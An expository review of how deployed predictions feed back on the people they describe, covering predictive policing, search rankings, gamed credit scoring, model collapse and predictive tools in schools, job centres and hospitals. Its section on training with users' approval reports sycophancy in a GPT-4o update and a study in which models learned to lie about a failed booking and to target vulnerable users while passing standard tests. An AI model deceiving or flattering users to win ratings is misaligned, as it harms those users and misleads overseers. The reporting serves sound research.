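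These results show that a model pretrained on general text can score extremely well on a familiar source and still do poorly on an unfamiliar one. RoBERTa is small by current standards, so the largest models may not fail in the same way. Broad training seems most likely to help when the input contains the answer but presents it in an unfamiliar form. Performance losses on tabular data about people often have a different cause, and it is still unproven that larger models would reduce them.

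### A measurement that would settle the matter

Most of these studies cannot show how large a typical shift is, because researchers chose datasets because models performed worse on them, or let vendors and hospitals refit the model between tests. In a better study, researchers would freeze several models and run them every year at a random sample of all the sites that might use them. They would define the outcome and the unit of counting in advance, and hide the predictions from staff so that staff could not act on them and change the results.

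With 10,000 complete cases a year, each site could measure a model's error rate to within 1.4 points. The researchers could then use a shared mix of files to separate out the part of each loss due to concept shift, as Liu and colleagues did, and repeat this with extra features to see how much of that part came from missing variables. A yearly test and a modest allowance would be enough for most institutions if the part due to concept shift stayed below 2 points at nearly every site and in nearly every year. If it often exceeded 8 points, an institution would need new outcomes from its own population each year before it could trust any rule.

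The study could cover places more easily than years. Twenty randomly chosen hospitals provide twenty tests of how a model performs at a new site, but five years provide only four year-to-year changes, and one recession or epidemic could affect every site at once. Census surveys already allow a version of this study for income, because they record the outcome for everyone interviewed, regardless of what any model predicted. Lenders have no repayment records for the applicants they refuse, so they would have to approve a random sample of those applicants every year and share the results with their competitors.

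## How strongly deployed predictions change the people they are about

A study that hides predictions from staff can measure population shifts with outside causes, but not changes that the predictions themselves cause. The strength of those changes matters because the proof that retraining converges assumes ρ is below 1, and ρ grows with the population's sensitivity to the model. None of the studies below measured ρ for a deployed system. In some, researchers observed real people reacting, while in others they estimated the reaction from records or simulated it from assumptions.

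### Patrols that follow recorded crime

When police patrol the areas with the most recorded crime, they record more crime there. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn. A department has one officer and two regions, A and B. Red balls stand for crimes recorded in A and black balls for crimes recorded in B. Each day has three steps.

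1. The department draws a ball at random and sends the officer to the region of that colour.
2. The officer finds a crime with a probability equal to the region's true crime rate.
3. The department puts the ball back, and adds another of the same colour if the officer found a crime.

Here is a possible run in which the officer finds a crime on half of all visits to either region.

| Day | Officer goes to | Crime found | Red and black balls afterwards | Chance of A next day |
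|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 1 and 1 | 50% |
| 1 | A | Yes | 2 and 1 | 67% |
| 2 | A | No | 2 and 1 | 67% |
| 3 | A | Yes | 3 and 1 | 75% |
| 4 | B | No | 3 and 1 | 75% |
| 5 | A | Yes | 4 and 1 | 80% |

After five days the department favours A by four to one, although the regions are identical. Half of all runs are this uneven after three finds, with one region holding four of the five balls. In the long run, A's share of patrols is equally likely to end up anywhere between 0 and 100%. But if a department has long records and starts with 609 red balls and 379 black ones, and the true crime rates are equal, A's share will almost always stay within about 3 points of 62%. The department therefore neither worsens nor corrects the old imbalance.

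When the rates differ, as in Ensign and colleagues' example of 10% and 11%, the urn eventually sends every patrol to the region with more crime. However, that result assumes the process runs forever. If the regions start with equal records and grow at the average pace, the 11% region's records would have to multiply about 31 billion times before it received 90% of patrols. The urn converges much faster when old records fade. Ensign and colleagues ran simulations of 1,000 days in which they removed each ball with a probability of 1% a day and took crime rates from estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. The urn converged on sending all patrols to the busier district.

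Departments also record crimes that residents report, wherever the officer happens to be. Let w be the weight of crimes that officers discover and 1 − w the weight of reported ones. If λ_A and λ_B are the true crime rates, and residents report crime in proportion to them, A's long-run share of patrols, x, satisfies

x = λ_A(wx + 1 − w) / [λ_A(wx + 1 − w) + λ_B(w(1 − x) + 1 − w)].

The right-hand side is A's share of new records, which must equal its share of patrols for the patrol share to stay constant. The table gives the solution for the busier region.

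| Regions compared | Share of crime | Patrols, discovered crimes only | Patrols, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rates of 11% and 10% | 52.4% | 100% | 53.6% |
| Oakland's two districts with most recorded incidents | 56.7% | 100% | 59.9% |
| Oakland's first district and a random one | 61.0% | 100% | 65.9% |

With equal weights, the error falls to between 1 and 5 percentage points. The strength of the loop therefore depends heavily on what share of the data comes from patrols. That share probably varies by offence, since victims report burglaries but seldom drug use.

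Ensign and colleagues also give a correction for discovered crimes. If the officer goes to A on 90% of days, the department discards 90% of the crimes found there and 10% of those found in B. With this correction, the urn converged to the true crime shares. Like off-policy evaluation, the correction works only if the department chooses where to send the officer partly at random and knows the probabilities.

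Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, studied police records from Oakland using a published algorithm from PredPol, a large vendor of policing software. They estimated drug use from a national health survey and found it spread fairly evenly across the city, while drug arrests were concentrated in two largely non-white, low-income areas. They then ran the algorithm on the police records for each day of 2011 and found that it would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. The algorithm reproduced an imbalance already in the records, so this result involves no feedback.

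Lum and Isaac then simulated feedback by adding 20% to the crimes recorded wherever the algorithm sent patrols. The algorithm's forecasts for targeted areas rose further and further above those for other areas. But they chose the 20% themselves, so the simulation shows what would happen if patrols increased recorded crime by that much, not whether patrols increase it.

Neither paper measures true crime or the effect of a deployed system. Ensign and colleagues hold crime rates fixed, which rules out deterrence, and Lum and Isaac rely on survey estimates of drug use. No Oakland officer followed these predictions, and Motherboard's *Minority Retort* reports that the city's police turned down predictive policing. PredPol told Mic that it does not predict drug crimes because police can enforce drug laws selectively (*Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*).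 That addresses the concern about drug crimes, but a milder feedback loop could still arise with other offences that officers discover themselves.

According to The Markup (2021), PredPol's founders used data from actual patrols in Los Angeles and found about the same overall arrest rate for people of colour whether the software or human analysts had predicted the hot spots. This compares two ways to direct patrols, and both could suffer from the same feedback loop if analysts also rely on police records.

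### Clicks that follow the ranking

The evidence on online search comes from a randomised experiment with real users. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured what they call performative power, which is how much a platform can change its users' behaviour by changing its algorithm. Let z₀(q) be the outcome of search q under the current algorithm, and z_a(q) the outcome under an alternative a. Performative power is

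PP = the maximum over a of the average over q of E|z₀(q) − z_a(q)|,

where a ranges over a stated set of alternatives. In the experiment, z is 1 if the user clicks the result that the search engine originally ranked first, and 0 otherwise. The change in that result's average click rate gives a lower limit on performative power, because individual changes in opposite directions cancel out in the average.

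The researchers could not change Google's algorithm, so they wrote a browser extension that rearranged the page before users saw it. For each search, it randomly showed either the original page or one of several alternatives, such as one with the first two results swapped. Over five months, 85 participants made about 57,000 clicks, and the researchers analyzed 45,625 of them. Almost 99% were on Google.

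The top result received 43% of clicks in its usual place and 24% when the extension moved it down one position, a loss of 19 percentage points. Moving it down two positions lowered its share by 27 points. On pages where Google showed shopping boxes, a one-place demotion combined with adverts and boxes reduced its clicks by 66%, but these pages made up only 3.2% of the data.

A single swap therefore moved the distribution of clicks by at least 19 points in total variation, compared with 5 to 10 points in the earlier lending examples. In every order the researchers tested, the first result received the most clicks on average. An engine that ranked results by raw clicks would tend to keep any of these orders, so the researchers describe them all as close to performatively stable. Retraining would settle because users follow the ranking, so its stability is not evidence that the ranking is the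 best one. Google's order reflected relevance to some extent, since its top choice drew more clicks in first place than other results did there.

The participants were people the researchers knew or contacted, so the exact percentages may not apply to all users. However, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that the European Commission reported that a two-place demotion had a similar effect in the United Kingdom. The experiment measured only immediate clicks and did not test whether rankings change what people want or which websites survive.

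Estimating the effect on a whole business requires further assumptions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner suppose that a shopping site gets 80% of its search referrals from Google, and 70% of those when it is among the top two results. They assume that the average effect for those two positions is 80% of the measured 66% loss. Under these assumptions, Google could redirect about 30% of the site's search traffic (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66).

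An earlier estimate for search adverts was much smaller in absolute terms. *Performative Power* (2022) uses observational data in which an advert in the first slot got 0.0048 more clicks per display than one in the second. This is an increase of about 21%, but it changes the outcome of only one display in 208. Whether this counts as strong feedback depends on whether the concern is the advertiser's income or the accuracy of a click forecast.

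### People who learn what the rule rewards

Unlike the users in the search experiment, loan applicants have a reason to try to influence the algorithm. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight studied this in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020). They worked in Kenya, where lenders offer small loans based on how people use their phones. They recruited 1,557 people in Nairobi to install an app that recorded calls, texts and other phone use, but not their content. Financial rules prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid cash rewards instead.

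In some weeks, the app offered each person money for one randomly chosen behaviour. Each extra cent offered per text raised the number sent by about 25 a week. Each extra cent offered per person called during working hours raised the number of people called by only about 0.5. Participants could change outgoing communication more easily than incoming communication, and texts more easily than calls. Because the app assigned rewards at random, the observed differences in behaviour show the effect of the incentives.

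Björkegren and colleagues used these reactions to estimate how costly each behaviour is to change. Their method then chooses the weights β of a scoring rule to minimise the average of

[y − β₀ − β·(x + C⁻¹β)]²,

where y is the characteristic to predict, x is the person's usual behaviour, and C contains the costs of changing it. The term C⁻¹β is the predicted manipulation. For a single behaviour with weight b and cost c, it is b/c, so a behaviour that costs twice as much to change moves half as far. An ordinary method leaves this term out and may put a large weight on something as cheap as sending texts.

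A lender can't correct for manipulation by subtracting the same amount from everyone, because some people can game the rule more easily than others. The researchers estimate that a person at the 90th percentile of ability to game the rule finds it 2.5 times as easy as one at the 10th. If the rule leads the person at the 10th percentile to send 10 extra texts, it leads the person at the 90th to send 25, and the difference of 15 looks like a real difference between them.

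In the last stage, the app offered participants up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if their phone use led it to classify them as, for example, high earners. Some participants also received details of the rule. Disclosure reduced the predictive performance of ordinary rules by 23% on average, and of the new rules by about 8%. These figures come from the paper's April 2020 version. A later version, titled *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026), has replaced it.

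The experiment is good evidence that people respond to a rule within a week when they are paid to. It is weaker evidence of how large the effect would be in lending. A loan may be worth more than these rewards, and borrowers have longer to experiment, although the researchers partly allowed for this by discussing ways to change each behaviour with participants. The original predictions were also weak. Phone use explained only about 2% of the variation in income, so a rule predicting income had little accuracy to lose.

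### Training on users' approval

Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the signal includes users' ratings, the model can raise its score by giving better answers or by sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model in the company's chatbot, ChatGPT, that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

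The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Before release, the results of OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update in a randomised comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update.

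The cause of the observed change in behaviour was not isolated, because OpenAI had made several changes at once, and it called its own explanation an early assessment. The randomised comparison also had a weakness. It measured approval, which the new reward had trained the model to obtain, so a good result could mean that the model was more helpful or more flattering.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of ratings by simulating the users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to behave safely, and repeatedly trained it on conversations rated by other language models playing the users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Simulated users disliked hearing about errors and could not see the tool's output, so the model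 learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users wanted encouragement for harmful habits such as drug use, and the model learned to give it.

Even when only 2% of simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from the conversation and behaved properly with the rest. Average scores can miss this. Suppose 98% of users approve of sound advice 80% of the time, while the other 2% approve of sound advice 40% of the time and harmful encouragement 90% of the time. Giving everyone sound advice gives an average approval of 79.2%, but giving the vulnerable 2% harmful encouragement instead raises it to 80.2%. Training therefore favours the second policy, and an operator who watches the average sees a one-point improvement.

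Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2% vulnerable users. Mixing safety examples into the training data did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data. Filtering out conversations that another model classified as harmful worked better in some settings. In the booking task, however, the model trained on filtered conversations stopped lying about success and learned to talk users out of booking.

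These results depend on simulated users, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the reactions were unrealistic. They did not test real users, partly for ethical reasons, but point to a separate study in which training on human ratings taught models to mislead human evaluators. The simulations show that ratings with a known flaw can produce targeted harm. Data from deployed systems are needed to learn how many real users would reward such answers and how far current training methods would exploit those users.

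### Models trained on the output of models

A language model can also directly change the data later models train on, because people publish its text and developers collect it. In 2023 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues named the resulting decline in later models "model collapse". According to *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024), they found that models inevitably degrade when each trains only on the previous model's output.

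Estimating an average shows the basic mechanism. Suppose the first model estimates a population's average from n real cases, and each later model receives n artificial cases generated around the previous estimate with the same spread. If each model uses only the latest batch, the sampling error in every batch adds the same amount to the expected squared error. If each model uses all the data so far, the k-th batch makes up only 1/k of the total, so it adds 1/k² of that amount. The table gives the expected squared error as a multiple of the first model's.

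| Generation | Latest batch only | All data so far | Real share of all data so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 | 50% |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 | 10% |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 | 1% |

The second column grows without limit, while the third never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, even though the share of real data falls towards zero. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) argues from experiments and theory that keeping the original data in this way avoids collapse rather than just delaying it.

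*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) concludes, less hopefully, that collapse generally persists unless the artificial share of the training data shrinks to zero. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) suggests that part of the disagreement is over what counts as collapse. In the table, the model at generation 100 is only a little worse than the first. But 100 batches of real data would have cut the squared error to a hundredth of the first model's, so the error is 163 times as large as it could have been. Keeping the original data prevents runaway decline, but artificial data cannot replace new observations.

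*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that a standard fitting method avoids collapse on accumulating data if the models are sufficiently well-behaved, but that some models collapse severely even when data accumulate. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis, gives a lower bound on the damage from pure replacement, with an exponent that grows with the square of the number of generations, and states that even 1% real data changes this result. That rate does not hold in general, since the squared error in the table grows only linearly with the number of generations.

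All of this evidence comes from theorems and controlled experiments, which do not measure how much artificial text commercial developers use, how well they filter it, or whether their models have got worse as a result. A lender faces a similar risk if it fills in refused applicants' missing outcomes with its own predictions and then retrains its model on them.

### Measuring the strength of a loop

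An institution can measure how people react to its predictions if it logs each one and varies some of them at random. Suppose an employment agency adds 10 percentage points to the displayed risk of long-term unemployment for a random half of its clients. If the long-term unemployment rate is then 3 points higher in that half than in the other, each point added to the forecast raises the rate by 0.3 points. If the response is linear and the forecasts are fitted by squared error, this slope is ρ.

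If about half of the clients stay unemployed, the agency needs about 9,600 clients to measure the slope to within 0.2 with 95% confidence. Changing the forecasts by only 1 point would mislead clients less but would require 100 times as many of them. A forecast that everyone sees is harder to test. Running 9,600 independent trials of the earlier weekly petrol shortage forecast in one town would take about 185 years, so the agency would have to vary forecasts across many towns.

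A single round also cannot show whether effects build up. A lender with 40 branches could let a random 20 retrain their scorecards each year on their own records while the others keep a frozen scorecard, and compare the two groups every year. To measure how much the retrained branches' own decisions had distorted their data, the lender would also need to approve a small random share of the applicants those branches would otherwise refuse.

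The log must include how each outcome came to be recorded. A police department should separate crimes that patrols discovered from those that residents reported, and record how likely each patrol was to be sent. It would also need a survey of victims to check whether reported crime tracks actual crime. A chatbot's operator could randomise whether ratings enter the training reward, but would have to judge the result by something other than ratings, such as whether the advice was sound or how users were doing months later.

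## Whether acting on predictions has improved outcomes

Schools, job centres, courts and hospitals adopt predictive tools so that more students graduate, more jobseekers find work and fewer patients die. Researchers have measured some of these effects, which range from sizeable gains to none. Several of the gains came from programmes that combined predictions with other changes, such as extra staff, so whether a gain can be credited to the prediction depends on what the study compared.

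### Early warnings in Wisconsin schools

Wisconsin launched its Dropout Early Warning System in 2012, partly to reduce racial gaps in graduation. Its models use more than 40 features, including test scores, family income and school size, to estimate the chance that a pupil in grades 5 to 8 will finish high school on time. They also label each pupil low, moderate or high risk. High school counsellors use the predictions to decide which new pupils to help first.

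*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined the predictions for about 215,000 pupils. Nearly 97% of those labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% at moderate risk and under 70% at high risk. The AUC was 0.80, below the 0.86 estimated in earlier work, possibly because the population had changed or because schools had helped some high-risk pupils graduate.

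The scores ranked pupils well overall but underestimated their chances of graduating, especially for White pupils. Among pupils whose actual graduation rate was 80%, White pupils had scores of about 0.35 and non-White pupils about 0.60. A school that helped pupils with the lowest scores first would therefore put White pupils ahead of non-White pupils who were equally likely to drop out.

To estimate whether the labels helped anyone, the researchers looked for a jump in graduation rates at the score cut-offs between labels. For nearly all pupils, the system adds 0.03 to the score and assigns the high-risk label if the total is below 0.785, which puts the cut-off at a score of about 0.755.

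Among 1,888 pupils close to the cut-off, the high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). The estimated effect of the moderate-risk label, compared with the low-risk one, was 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). An effect of 4.8 points would be valuable, since it is about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the researchers would need about 7,700 pupils near the cut-off, or some 16 yearly cohorts instead of four, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The study neither shows a benefit nor rules one out. It also covers only the label's effect on pupils near the cut-off, and help might do more or less for those at the highest risk.

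Perdomo and colleagues also question whether schools need individual scores. Adding a pupil's own test scores, absences and disciplinary record to a model that already uses school and district data makes it only slightly better at identifying future dropouts. Five schools account for 10% of all dropouts in the state. They argue that Wisconsin could choose whom to help from school and district data alone and raise graduation just as much. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that this approach would also be much easier to act on.

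The argument assumes that help works equally well for every pupil who is not already very likely to graduate. Suppose a tutoring scheme has 1,000 places. If places are assigned using individual scores, 30% of the chosen pupils would drop out without tutoring, compared with 20% if places are assigned using school data. If tutoring raises every pupil's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, either method produces 50 more graduates. If it instead prevents a fifth of dropouts, using individual scores produces 60 more graduates and using school data produces 40 more. The Wisconsin estimates are too imprecise to show which assumption is closer to the truth. The researchers also warn against applying their conclusion to places with a very different social geography, such as New York City.

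Randomised trials of early warning systems in schools have mostly measured shorter-term results. In 2014 the US Department of Education ran a trial in 73 schools with about 38,000 pupils, and assigned roughly half the schools to adopt such a system. According to Perdomo and colleagues, chronic absence was slightly lower in those schools after a year, but the system had no effect on suspensions or on the share of pupils with low grades. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) describes the same trial more favourably, as evidence that these systems can also reduce course failure. A two-year trial in 41 schools had results similar to those Perdomo and colleagues describe.

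### Advising at eleven universities

A longer American trial, Monitoring Advising Analytics to Promote Success (MAAPS), followed university students for six years. It began in 2016 at 11 public universities and enrolled students who came from low-income families or were the first in their family to attend university. In addition to ordinary advising, half of them got a dedicated adviser, who usually had no more than 150 students. The adviser helped them plan their degrees and contacted them when alerts, some from predictive software, suggested they were in trouble.

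*MAAPS Advising Experiment* (Rossman, Kurzweil and Lewis, 2023) reports that 70% of students in each group had graduated after six years. With 10,037 students, the margin of error is about 2 points either way, so a large average benefit is very unlikely. Arnold Ventures, which funded the follow-up, considers the study well conducted and reports the same result in its review, *Long-term follow-up of a randomized controlled trial*.

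*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* cites a more favourable figure from one of the 11 universities, but not the overall result. At Georgia State, 68% of the students with a MAAPS adviser graduated, compared with 61% of the others. With a sample of 964 students, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly 1 to 13 points.

This gain may be real, because Georgia State led the project, already had a centralised advising system and good alerts, and was the only university to continue the programme after the third year. But Rossman and colleagues counted any result with a p-value below 0.10 as significant. With 11 universities and two outcomes, about two of the 22 comparisons would be significant by chance. Two were significant, this gain and a 5-point fall at the University of California, Riverside, in the share of students who had graduated or were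 still enrolled. Georgia State's p-value was 0.018, but if the programme had no effect anywhere, there would still be about an 18% chance of a graduation result that strong in at least one of the 11 universities.

Rossman and colleagues also tested whether the effect at Georgia State differed from the effect elsewhere. They estimated a difference of 8 points, with a standard error below 1 point. That standard error seems too small, because the Georgia State effect alone has a standard error of 3 points.

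Almost all of the gain at Georgia State was among Black students, whose graduation rate rose from 55% to 70%. For other students it was 68% without the programme and 69% with it. The researchers suggest that Black students benefited partly because they had more contact with advisers. Advisers recorded an average of 23.3 interactions per Black student and 21.2 per non-Black student, but this 10% difference is unlikely to explain such unequal effects by itself.

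Even if the gain is real, it is poor evidence that the predictions helped. Georgia State's trial mainly compared more advising with less, because students in the comparison group also received outreach based on data, but less intensively. Arnold Ventures' *Positive impacts on bachelor's degree receipt in a randomized controlled trial* describes Bottom Line, a programme in which full-time advisers guide low-income students into and through college. The programme raised the share who earned a degree by about 8 percentage points, so advisers may be able to produce a gain as large as Georgia State's without predictive alerts.

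Many students never received the programme as planned, so the overall null result does not show that alerts are useless. A few universities had no working alert system for the first half of the programme. At four universities, between a third and a half of the students assigned an adviser had not met them by the end of the second year. Some students preferred their usual adviser or did not understand the new one's role.

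### Recommendations to Swiss caseworkers

In 2005 the Swiss government tested a tool that estimated how much each jobseeker would gain from each kind of employment programme, rather than only their risk of staying unemployed. For one person, it forecast 6.7 months of stable employment in the next year with no programme for now, 6.1 with computer training, and 2.7 with a job search course. Earlier Swiss studies had suggested that caseworkers chose programmes no better than random assignment.

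Behncke, Frölich and Lechner (2009), in *Targeting Labour Market Programmes*, randomly gave 146 caseworkers access to the forecasts and withheld them from 137 others. The first group was responsible for 18,713 jobseekers and the second for 16,677. The researchers still computed forecasts for the second group's jobseekers, to see how often those caseworkers would agree with the tool by chance.

Caseworkers chose the tool's top recommendation for 12% of jobseekers, whether or not they had access to the tool. Counting any option that the tool rated among the best, the figure was 29% in both groups. These figures leave out Geneva, where caseworkers rarely opened the forecasts. Overall, caseworkers opened them for only 37% of the jobseekers they could have checked, and 15% of caseworkers never opened any.

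The forecasts might still have helped when caseworkers read them. To test this, the researchers divided the difference in outcomes between the two randomised groups by the share of forecasts that caseworkers had opened. They could not compare jobseekers whose forecasts were opened with the rest, because caseworkers had chosen which ones to open. This estimate also showed no clear effect on the choice of programme or on later employment.

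Behncke and colleagues suggest that caseworkers who ignored the tool trusted their own judgement more or feared losing their freedom to decide. The tool was designed to maximise stable employment over the next year, but in a survey about 40% of Swiss caseworkers said that their main aim for a client with few qualifications was to improve the client's personal situation. Only 25% chose a rapid return to work, the goal given most weight in Swiss law. Some of the caseworkers who ignored the tool may therefore have understood it and disagreed with its purpose.

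American job centres left their staff less choice. They ranked people by their predicted chance of using up their unemployment benefits and automatically referred those at the top to services until the places ran out. A randomised study in Kentucky found that the programme shortened the time on benefits by 2.2 weeks. But Black and colleagues also found that the prediction was generally unrelated to how much the services helped. The gain is therefore evidence that the services worked, or that compulsory attendance pushed people to find work, but not that choosing people by risk improved the results.

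A pilot in Michigan provides better evidence that prediction itself helps, because it compared targeted referrals of welfare recipients with random ones. Behncke and colleagues say its evaluation suggested that targeting improved employment and was worth the cost, but they do not say how large the benefits were.

### Courts and hospitals

Over 60% of Americans live in places where courts use risk scores in pretrial decisions. New Jersey introduced one statewide in 2017, and the state's use of pretrial detention later fell by 67%. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* warns that the effects of these scores are hard to separate from those of wider reforms made at the same time. If prosecutors and judges had already decided to jail fewer people, detention might have fallen without any score.

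Albright's natural experiment gives clearer evidence that recommendations can change judges' decisions, since judges were more lenient in marginal cases when the recommendation was lenient. Whether this is an improvement depends on what happens to the additional people released, including how many miss their court dates, commit offences, or keep a job they would have lost in jail.

One hospital sepsis warning system increased the treatment patients received, and deaths fell after another came into use. More treatment does not always mean better health, and a before-and-after comparison of deaths can mislead even if nothing else in the hospital changes. Suppose a hospital diagnoses sepsis in 100 patients a year and 20 of them die. An alert then leads doctors to diagnose 25 milder cases they used to miss, in patients who would all have recovered anyway. Now 20 of 125 diagnosed patients die,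 so the death rate has fallen from 20% to 16% even though the alert saved no one. A trial that randomises access to the alert and counts deaths among all patients would avoid this mistake.

Showing that a tool prevents harm is also much harder than showing that it reduces errors. Suppose a language model checks doctors' decisions and cuts the number of errors from 12 to 9 per 100 visits. A randomised trial needs about 3,300 visits for an 80% chance of detecting that change. If 3% of errors lead to serious harm, and serious harm has no other cause, the tool lowers the rate of serious harm from 0.36% to 0.27%. A trial needs about 122,000 visits for the same chance of detecting this smaller change. The tool might also prevent mostly harmless errors, or introduce rare but serious ones that reviewers don't notice. A fall in recorded errors is therefore a reason to run a larger trial, but not enough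 to conclude that patients are better off.

### Where the gains came from

The table compares the main cases. The range for Wisconsin is the published 95% confidence interval, and those for MAAPS are approximate.

| Case | The prediction | Change in decisions | Change in outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin schools | AUC estimated at 0.86, later 0.80 | Schools could choose how to respond | Graduation up 4.8 points at the cut-off (−2.0 to 11.6) |
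| MAAPS, all 11 universities | Alerts of varying quality | More advising, but uneven | No difference in graduation (within about 2 points) |
| MAAPS, Georgia State | Good alerts, already in use | More intensive advising | Graduation up 7 points (1 to 13) |
| Swiss job centres | Forecast for each programme | None | No clear effect on employment |
| Kentucky job centres | Risk score unrelated to benefit | Automatic referral to services | 2.2 fewer weeks on benefits |
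| New Jersey courts | Risk score | Detention down 67%, alongside wider reforms | Effect of the score unknown |

Only the Wisconsin row has a standard accuracy figure, so these cases cannot show whether more accurate models help people more. They do show how little accuracy can achieve by itself. If a prediction affects people only through decisions, then

average effect = share of people whose decision changes × average benefit to those people.

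In Switzerland the predictions hardly changed what was done, so even perfect forecasts would have had little or no effect. In Kentucky automatic referral meant that predictions strongly affected who was referred to services, and those services shortened people's time on benefits. In Wisconsin it is not known how much the high-risk label changed what schools did, or how much any extra help improved graduation. If the label led schools to give extra help to one in four pupils at the cut-off, that help would have had to raise their chance of graduating by 19 points to produce the estimated effect. Few forms of help are likely to work so well, so either the label changed what schools did for many more pupils, or the true effect is smaller than the estimate.

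The formula also limits how much an institution can gain by replacing a simple rule with a more accurate one. Suppose a state has 1,000 tutoring places and would give 700 of them to the same pupils whether it used individual scores or school data. The choice of method then affects only the other 300 places. If tutoring raises the chance of graduating by 5 percentage points more for the pupils chosen by their scores than for those they replace, the state gets 15 more graduates. It might do better to spend the money on extra tutors instead of the scoring system.

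Among these cases, the clearest gains were at Georgia State and in Kentucky. Both institutions provided a service that people would otherwise have received less of or not at all, and both had a reliable way to deliver it. This pattern fits the formula, but the cases are few and differ in many other ways, and the Georgia State result may be partly due to chance.

### Trials that would isolate the prediction

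A university could measure the effect of alerts by randomly assigning students to ordinary advising, an adviser with a small caseload, or such an adviser with predictive alerts, and then comparing the last two groups. If the alerts raised the graduation rate from 66% to 68%, the trial would need about 8,700 students in each of those two groups for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. MAAPS had about 5,000 students in each of its two groups, so it would have been too small to detect this effect reliably even if every university had carried out the programme perfectly.

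Wisconsin could provide the same number of tutoring places per pupil in every district, and randomly assign districts to fill them using individual scores, school data or counsellors' judgement. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) argues that a prediction system should also be judged against investments that need no prediction, such as teacher training or better facilities. Some districts in the trial could therefore spend the same money on these instead.

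For job centres, the obstacle is getting caseworkers to use the forecasts. Behncke and colleagues propose paying them to follow recommendations during a pilot, which would show whether the advice is good. A centre could instead make the top recommendation the default and require a written reason for departing from it. Caseworkers could still use what they know about a client, and comparing outcomes between centres with and without the default would show whether the arrangement helps.

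A child protection agency could randomise whether the staff who take calls see a family's risk score. Investigations and placements in care would be poor measures of maltreatment in such a trial, because seeing the score may itself change how many of each there are. If they increased, the tool would appear to cause the harm it is meant to prevent. Hospital records of injuries for all the children named in calls would be a better measure, since they do not depend on whom the agency chose to investigate.
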